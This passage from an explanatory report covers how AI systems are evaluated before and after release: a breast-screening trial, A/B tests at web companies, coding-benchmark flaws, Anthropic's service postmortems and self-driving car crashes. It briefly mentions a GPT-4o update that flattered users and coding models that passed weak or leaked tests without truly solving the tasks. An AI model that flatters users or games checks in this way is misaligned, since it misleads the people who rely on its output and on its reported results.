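The percentages correspond to about 340 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 260 in the other, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of women with cancer, yet the AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest of the extra cancers probably grew so slowly that similar cancers in the control group were still undiagnosed when the count ended. Finding such a cancer early helps a woman if it would later have become dangerous; otherwise it leads to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75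 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but the researchers present that comparison as descriptive. The trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

### What made it succeed

The trial shows that the whole arrangement worked better than double reading in this programme. The software's sorting of mammograms and its help with detection were introduced together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

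One plausible explanation is that sorting directed the second radiologist's time to the women most likely to have cancer. The software may also have drawn attention to small signs that both readers would have overlooked, and radiologists may have filtered out its false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) gives some support to the last explanation. On stored images from five screening services, another AI system found more cancers than the first human reader but would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with the reader's 5.5%. In the Swedish trial, where radiologists made the decisions, an interim analysis cited in *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

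The improvement may not depend on sorting the mammograms. In another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software acted as an independent third reader. This also did better than conventional reading, but it did not reduce the number of first or second readings.

The setting probably helped too. Sweden already had an organised programme with trained radiologists and a route to further tests, while the Thai clinics had to fit a new system around poor lighting and slow connections. Both groups in the Swedish trial had these advantages, so comparing them cannot show how much the setting contributed.

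A laboratory test might have misrepresented the software's value. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. When radiologists read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, they had caught 61% of the cancers, with a specificity of 98%. The high share of cancers in the test apparently made the readers more suspicious, and the software, calibrated for ordinary screening, made them less so. Correcting for the base rate afterwards would not fix this, because the base rate had changed how the radiologists judged the images.

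Researchers could tell the explanations apart by giving one group of radiologists only the sorting and another only the help with detection. Each group would need to screen tens of thousands of women, and the interval cancers would again take two years to appear.

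## Field results in software products and coding agents

Large online services can run a randomised trial in about two weeks, because they have millions of users and quickly learn whether someone clicked or bought something. So they have compared offline scores with live results far more often than hospitals have. A better offline score often fails to improve live results. Coding agents have a similar problem, since code can pass every test and still be unfit to use.

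### Releasing a model in stages

A cautious company usually starts with shadow running, in which the new model processes copies of live requests but users don't see its output. Engineers can then score the same requests offline and compare the results. LinkedIn's engineers found many bugs this way in the software that served their new feed-ranking model, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

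A limited release then gives the model to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and expands if nothing goes wrong. This reduces the damage from crashes and gross errors but can miss rare failures. After 3,000 users without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be one in 1,000 users.

To find out whether the new model is actually better, the company needs an A/B test, which involves four decisions:

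- Chance assigns each user to the old or the new model, and the user stays there for the whole test. If users chose for themselves, the keenest might pick the new version and make it look better than it is.
- The team names a primary outcome in advance, such as the share of visitors who book. If it checked 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, a useless model would have a 64% chance of appearing to change at least one.
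- Guardrail measures track what must not get worse, such as response time, complaints or revenue.
- The team calculates beforehand how many users it needs.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a common rule for the last step is

users per group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the usual rate and *d* is the smallest change worth detecting. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting such a change. If 3% of visitors normally book, detecting a rise to 3.15% takes about 207,000 users per group, and detecting a rise to 3.03% takes 5.2 million.

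Guardrails can be hard to interpret. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes three tests of a ranking model at a delivery company. Each test lasted two or three weeks and included half of the registered users in the test countries. The first version raised first-time orders from a store by 5.5% and overall conversion (the share of visits that end in an order) by 0.16%. The third version reduced advertising revenue by 0.43%. The team took this as a sign that the new ranking worked, because the advertisements still relied on a variant of the old one. That may be right, but a team that sets an acceptable loss before the test doesn't have to decide afterwards whether a loss is good news. A guardrail also has to measure the right thing, and the A/B tests of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users had no guardrail for flattery.

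### Booking.com's 150 models

In 2019, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez reviewed about 150 models in use at the travel site Booking.com. The Morning Paper's *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) summarises their findings. Machine learning projects tended to bring higher returns than the company's other successful projects, but improving a model's offline score did not reliably improve the business result.

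The reviewers compared the change in offline score with the change in a business measure, such as conversion, for 23 classifiers and rankers. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1. With so few comparisons, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a weak positive relation is possible but a strong one is unlikely. A strong relation was also harder to find in this sample because the easiest gains were gone. Each new model was tested against one that had already been shown to work in a live test, according to slides by Motohashi (2019), *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*.

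Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak relation. Some products may have had little room left to improve. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle customers. In other cases, the offline score measured a poor proxy. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, but the choice overwhelmed them and they booked less.

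Good models are also hard to tell apart because they mostly agree. Motohashi gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time and a successor that corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The two differ in only about 15% of cases, so a test on all users dilutes any effect to 15% of its size. By the sample-size rule, detecting the diluted effect takes 1/0.15², or about 44, times as many users. If the team counts only users for whom the models disagree, it needs 1/0.15, or about seven, times as many visitors. This reduces the required traffic by a factor of nearly seven, provided that the team identifies these users in the same way in both groups.

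Speed matters as well as accuracy. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages, an increase of about 30% in response time cost about 0.5% of conversion. A larger network could therefore lose more bookings through delay than it gains through better predictions. To separate the two effects, a company can use three groups:

| Group | Model runs | User sees its output |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
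| B | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |

The difference between A and B measures how much the delay hurts, and the difference between B and C measures how much the predictions help.

### Airbnb's search

Haldar, Abdool and colleagues (2018), in *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search*, give an unusually candid account of replacing boosted decision trees with neural networks. Their main offline score rewards a model for placing the home that a guest eventually booked near the top of the list. If that home is in position *k*, the score for the search is

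1 / log₂(1 + *k*)

This gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

The first network the team managed to deploy was small, with a single layer of 32 units, and brought no more bookings than the trees. The team still found it useful because it proved that their software could serve a network to live users. The first real gain came from training the network on pairs of homes that the same guest had seen, one booked and one not, with each pair weighted by how much swapping the two would change the score. Moving the booked home from second to first place adds 0.37 to the score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds only 0.01, so training concentrated on the top of the list.

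The team next combined three kinds of model, because models with similar test scores had ranked quite different homes higher. The combination became very complicated. The team then replaced it with a plain network of two hidden layers, which was possible because they used ten times as much training data.

Haldar and colleagues write that failed attempts outnumbered successful ones. In one failed attempt, they gave every home its own set of learned numbers, which works well for words and online videos. The score improved on the training data but not on the test data. The network had too little data about each home, because a home can have at most 365 bookings a year and usually has far fewer, while a video can have any number of viewers.

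To get more data, the team trained a network to predict long page views as well as bookings. Long views were far more common than bookings and correlated with them. In a live test, long views rose by a large margin but bookings did not change, so the test would have looked like a success if page views had been its primary outcome. Among the homes with many long views and few bookings, some were expensive, some had descriptions that were hard to follow, and some were unusual or funny. The system ranked homes only by the predicted chance of booking, but the extra label still affected the ranking because both predictions used the same hidden layer.

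Another change, adding carefully designed noise to the training data, improved the offline score by about 1% but produced no statistically significant live gain. Overall, the move to deep learning increased bookings substantially, and Haldar and colleagues recommend it to others. They conclude that a network can't simply replace the old model, because the data and surrounding software have to change too.

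### When offline scores predict live results

Offline scores can be much more reliable than Booking.com's were. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 36 offline measures with live results for 114 pairs of Amazon search models. The live tests used interleaving, which merges both models' results into one list for the same customer and is far more sensitive than an A/B test. The best measures picked the better model in 94% of all pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference.

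The choice of label made a large difference. The best measures used actual purchases, which the live test also counted, on searches replayed soon after customers made them. Measures based on an estimated probability of purchase picked the better model in only 62% to 75% of all pairs, against 50% for guessing. Amazon's result is also easier to achieve than a high correlation would have been at Booking.com, because a measure only has to identify the better model, not predict the size of the gain.

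More recent accounts show how the steps between a model and its users can erase its offline gains. At Pinterest, new models for predicting which advertisements lead to purchases had 20% to 45% lower offline error than the old ones, but advertisers' cost per purchase stayed the same or got slightly worse, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026). Cheng, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest report that they ruled out slow responses and errors in the offline evaluation as causes. They also raised the new model's share of traffic from about 20% to 70%, in case the old model's larger share had put it at a disadvantage, but found no improvement.

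They then discovered that several important inputs in the training records never reached the live model. The live system also sometimes combined outputs from mismatched versions of two networks, one describing the user and the other the advertisement. Fixing these problems closed most of the gap between the tested and live systems. Even then, a better model did not always lower costs, because later stages choose among the advertisements it passes on. LinkedIn found the same with a model that suggests people to its members. *PAIR* (2026) attributes the small live effect of a large offline gain partly to the ranking stage that follows.

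A company can also measure how well its offline score has predicted past tests. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this for a conversational assistant at Meta, where each live test takes seven days. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user returns within six hours of a conversation, ran it on each candidate's answers to 4,832 stored conversations, and used past A/B tests to convert differences in its score into expected changes in engagement. They then froze the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments:

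| | Raw classifier score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |

F1 combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that the score predicted. The raw score had reached 75.8% on an earlier set of comparisons, which included some used in development. A proxy that works for one group of experiments may therefore fail on the next. The converted score worked best when the two models clearly differed in ability. Li and colleagues use it to decide what to test first, but they still use A/B tests to decide what to release. The score and the A/B tests both measure engagement, which is only a proxy for how much the assistant helps.

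The software around a model can matter as much as the model does. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that suggests a programmer's next edit. With the model unchanged, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals per user by 22.4%. Dismissals fell by 10.1% after a later update to both the model and the editor, but this drop was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The amount of accepted code also fell, though the change was small enough to be due to chance. Fewer dismissals are a good sign only if users still accept as much useful code, because a system that suggested nothing would have no dismissals.

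### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

The best-known test of coding agents has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a problem description and the project's code, then writes a change. It succeeds if the change passes tests the agent cannot see, including tests from the original human-written fix.

In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to merge a change into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. A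 model with a merge rate of 34% therefore scores 50%.

The average merge rate was 35 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterward. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjusted gap is uncertain because its baseline comes from 47 changes and could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

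Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the code or did not solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

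The tests also rejected correct solutions. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the agent had not been asked to add.

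These flawed problems make up about 16% of the set, so if they had been impossible, no model could have scored above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one used information memorized from the project's later release notes, which mention a setting that the hidden tests required. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes or details of some problems from memory. This is a form of leakage, because a developer fixing a new bug has no published solution to remember.

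OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public problems. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% of them broken, and engineers put the figure at 34.1%. If 30% were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have gone to incomplete solutions, since the engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems was tests too weak to catch incomplete work.

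### Three reasons for a gap

A difference between a benchmark score and useful work can have at least three causes, and each needs a different response:

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | A correct solution fails because a function has the wrong name | Have engineers read passed and failed attempts |
| Missing ability | The agent cannot find the bug | Give it clear requirements, feedback and more attempts, and see whether it still fails |
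| Unmeasured requirement | The code works but ignores the project's conventions | State the requirement, and see whether the next attempt meets it |

A single attempt can involve more than one cause. If a change passes the tests without fixing the bug, the tests were too weak and the agent also failed at the task. Correcting those tests would lower the score, while removing needlessly strict tests would raise it. The METR results, which suggest that scores were too high, are therefore compatible with the OpenAI results, which suggest that some were too low.

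In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although the leading models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on their own. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial did not test beginners or people working on unfamiliar code, who might have gained more.

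In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. Many developers had also left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so the true saving may have been larger. Randomisation does not correct for tasks that never enter the trial, and this problem grows as people come to depend on the tool.

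### How quickly the results date

Scores on some realistic tests have risen very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index that gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Because the comparison is with finished professional work, it includes many requirements that an automatic test would miss. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so it still fell short on more than half of the projects. The same announcement reports scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

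METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a study published seven months after its experiments describes agents with about a quarter of the current horizon. The maintainers' reviews and both developer trials involved models more than seven months old.

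OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers tasks from the company's own research. In October 2026, its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR reports a similar success rate for much longer tasks, at 27 hours, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the models and scoring differ. METR's longest horizons also come from tasks with checkable answers, while everyday research tasks may depend on unwritten knowledge and preferences. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

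## After release: silent faults, drift and rare events

An A/B test lasts a few weeks, but companies run released systems for years. During that time, cameras age, engineers rewrite the surrounding software, and users encounter situations that no test included. Some of the resulting problems are silent faults, which worsen a system's output without causing an error message. Others come from rare events, in which a system may work as designed and still cause harm.

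### What to watch before the outcomes are known

The best measure of a released system is how often it turns out to be right, but a team may have to wait a long time to find out. A factory waits months for warranty claims, and the Swedish breast screening trial waited two years for interval cancers. In the meantime, a team can watch four other signals:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
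|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image brightness or missing values | New equipment, broken sensors, different users | A change in the right answer to the same input |
| Outputs, such as the share of alarms | A sudden change in the model's behaviour | Errors that cancel out |
| User corrections, such as overrides, repeated requests and complaints | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Mistakes that users do not notice |
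| A random sample checked by people | The error rate itself | Rare faults and small changes |

A change in the outputs can have several causes. The detector used earlier to illustrate base rates, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, raises an alarm on 6.7% of parts when 2% are defective. If the alarm rate climbs to 10%, the share of defective parts may have risen to 5.9%, or a dirty lens may have lowered the specificity to 91.6%. About 53% of the alarms would be right in the first case and only 18% in the second, so checking a few dozen alarms by hand should show which one happened.

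Detecting a small change in the error rate requires many more checked examples. By the sample-size rule for A/B tests, detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 7,600 from before the change and as many from after it. A weekly sample of a few hundred will reveal only large increases.

### Measuring drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after release. A common measure of it for a single input is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides the input's possible values into bins and compares the share of examples in each bin:

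PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*)

Here *e* is the expected share, usually from the training data, and *a* is the actual share now. Suppose a factory used to photograph half of its parts under lamp A and half under lamp B, and now photographs 70% under A and 30% under B:

(0.7 − 0.5) ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 indicates a minor change and one above 0.25 a large change. But small samples can produce high values by chance. With ten bins and 200 examples in each sample, the index averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed.

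Drift in the inputs can raise or lower a model's accuracy. If the factory's model is right on 98% of parts under lamp A and 90% under lamp B, the move to 70/30 raises its overall accuracy from 94% to 95.6%. A move to 30/70 would lower it to 92.4%, but the index would be 0.17 in both cases.

Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If the factory tightens its standard for scratches, the photographs look the same, but some of the model's answers that used to be right are now wrong. A low index therefore does not show that the model is still accurate. A high index is a reason to have people check a sample, but it does not show that the model needs retraining.

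### When live data differs from training data

Some differences between training data and live inputs are present from the first day of use, because separate programs prepare them. The training program processes stored records overnight, while the live program has only a few milliseconds. Suppose the training program replaces a missing customer age with the average, 40, while the live program replaces it with 0. Nothing crashes, because 0 is a valid number, but the network ranks products as if the customer were a newborn.

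*TFX* (2017), a paper on Google's machine learning platform, describes an early published example from the company's app store. Google's engineers compared the inputs logged by the live system with the training data from the same day, and found several that were always present in training but always missing in use. In an A/B test, removing this difference raised app installations from the store's main page by 2%. Pinterest's advertising models, which used newer technology, later had much the same fault.

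A team can prevent many such faults by saving the inputs that the live system used and training on those. It can also run the same example through both programs and check that the predictions match. Neither method helps if the fault is in the software that turns the model's numbers into an answer.

### Server faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude language models on three makes of chip, each of which needs its own software. In August and early September 2025, three faults in that software made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains the faults in unusual detail.

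The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

The second was a configuration error on servers with Google's chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it calculates. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some got computer code with obvious mistakes.

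The third fault had been present for months. To save time, the software on Google's chips used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the flaw. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround. The flaw then appeared, but only with certain settings, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

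Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting. One reason the company gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still complete the task. The small share of affected requests would also have made the decline harder to detect. Suppose a broken server lowers the success rate on a test from 80% to 60%. If that server handles 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, while the score on a test of 1,000 tasks varies by about 1.3 points by chance. Even if it handled 16% of requests, the overall rate would fall by only 3.2 points.

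Users' experience was quite different from that average. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's following messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

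Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty configuration and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. It added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems.

### Changes around the model in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the next series of complaints to a different source, three changes in the product around the model. The service through which other developers use Claude directly was unaffected.

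| Change | Intended benefit | Effect | Days before reversal or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (4 March) | Shorter waits | Less capable answers | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour (26 March) | Cheaper, faster restarts | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 |
| Instruction to write less (16 April) | Fewer words | Worse code | 4 |

The first change worked as intended. Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers, and in Anthropic's tests the medium setting was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users could choose the higher setting, but most kept the medium default, and many complained. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off. Its tests had measured capability and speed accurately enough, but could not measure how much capability users would give up for speed.

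The second was a programming error. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software should have deleted the old reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. The deletions also prevented the software from reusing stored computations, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

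This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and employees' own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the error in most sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Finding the cause took more than a week. Afterwards, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it could see all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

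The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. An initial test of the whole product could have caught this drop only if it had included that evaluation.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and has promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. More of its staff will use the exact version the public gets. The company published no measure of how much the first two changes lowered quality, so outsiders cannot tell which change did the most damage. In both years, users noticed the decline before the company's evaluations detected it, and Anthropic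 at first had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual complaints.

### The pedestrian whom Uber's software kept reclassifying

A language model's bad answers give users time to complain. A car may have only a few seconds to respond correctly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

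| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

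The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Suppose a person is 6 metres to the side of a car's path and, a second later, 4.6 metres. Those two positions give a speed of 1.4 metres a second, so the person will reach the path in just over three seconds. If the software discards the first position, it can't calculate a speed and treats the person as standing still. In Tempe, the software discarded her earlier positions repeatedly. Between changes in classification, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane.

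The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Its designers had not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians, although it could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if the classification stayed the same. The car's operator and her colleagues told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing this way during tests, so a list of driving conditions compiled from the operators' experience would have included such crossings.

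### Braking rules and the human monitor

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed not to brake for the next second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but it gave her no warning that the delay had begun. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. Otherwise it would slow the car gently and sound an alarm, which in this case came 0.2 seconds before impact.

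The car was travelling at 43 mph with about 22 metres to go, and it hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking without the one-second delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph under that limit, or to about 23 mph under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash. The car would have needed an earlier prediction to avoid the collision altogether.

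The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had built in an emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

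That left the operator as the main safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

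It also blamed Uber for failing to plan for this kind of inattention, which is a typical effect of supervising automation that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and its reliability made her job harder to do well, as a reliable machine also did for the operators at the cooker-hood factory. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

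After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changes, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system on. It also returned to two people per car. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

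Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what it had told the authorities. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

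The worst technical error came next, when the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to the recall notice published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. It was programmed to clear the road after a side impact, but it should have kept the car still after a frontal collision with a person. The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. One camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The car stopped when one of its wheels slipped against her body. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

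Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a stationary car blocks traffic and can cause another crash, but it is disastrous when a person is under the car. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for such help after any detected collision, which would do little harm in the ordinary cases. Uber's software had made the opposite mistake from Cruise's by waiting a second when it should have braked.

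Exponent found no hardware or software failure, although a mistake in the car's map contributed to the decision to move. A monitor that looked only for error messages would therefore have reported very little. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, but one injury in that distance is compatible with a true rate of roughly one per million miles. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November.

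### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise's handling of the facts was a separate failure, and it did the company at least as much harm. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) released, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging. Nobody pointed it out, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. City officials saw the full video that day and discussed the dragging with the company, but journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging began. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

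Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Its review covered 205,000 documents and 88 interviews, none with the regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

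Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports one day and ten days after the crash, although it gave the regulator the full video on the first day. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced a $500,000 fine and an agreement to defer prosecution (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). In the agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. That admission is stronger evidence about the written reports than the earlier finding by its own lawyers, because Cruise made it against its own interest. But it was part of a negotiated settlement, and no court tested the evidence about individual employees.

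### Waymo's safety record and its freeway failures

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

That same month, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes repeated cases in which the cars drove into active construction zones. One car also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). The state's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, its second such pause of the year.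 It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Waymo issued more recalls after the ban, Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. By the end of November, it still had no fix for one of the problems, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

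The good record on injury crashes is compatible with the failures, partly because some failures injure nobody. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody does not add to the count, however dangerous the manoeuvre was for the workers there.

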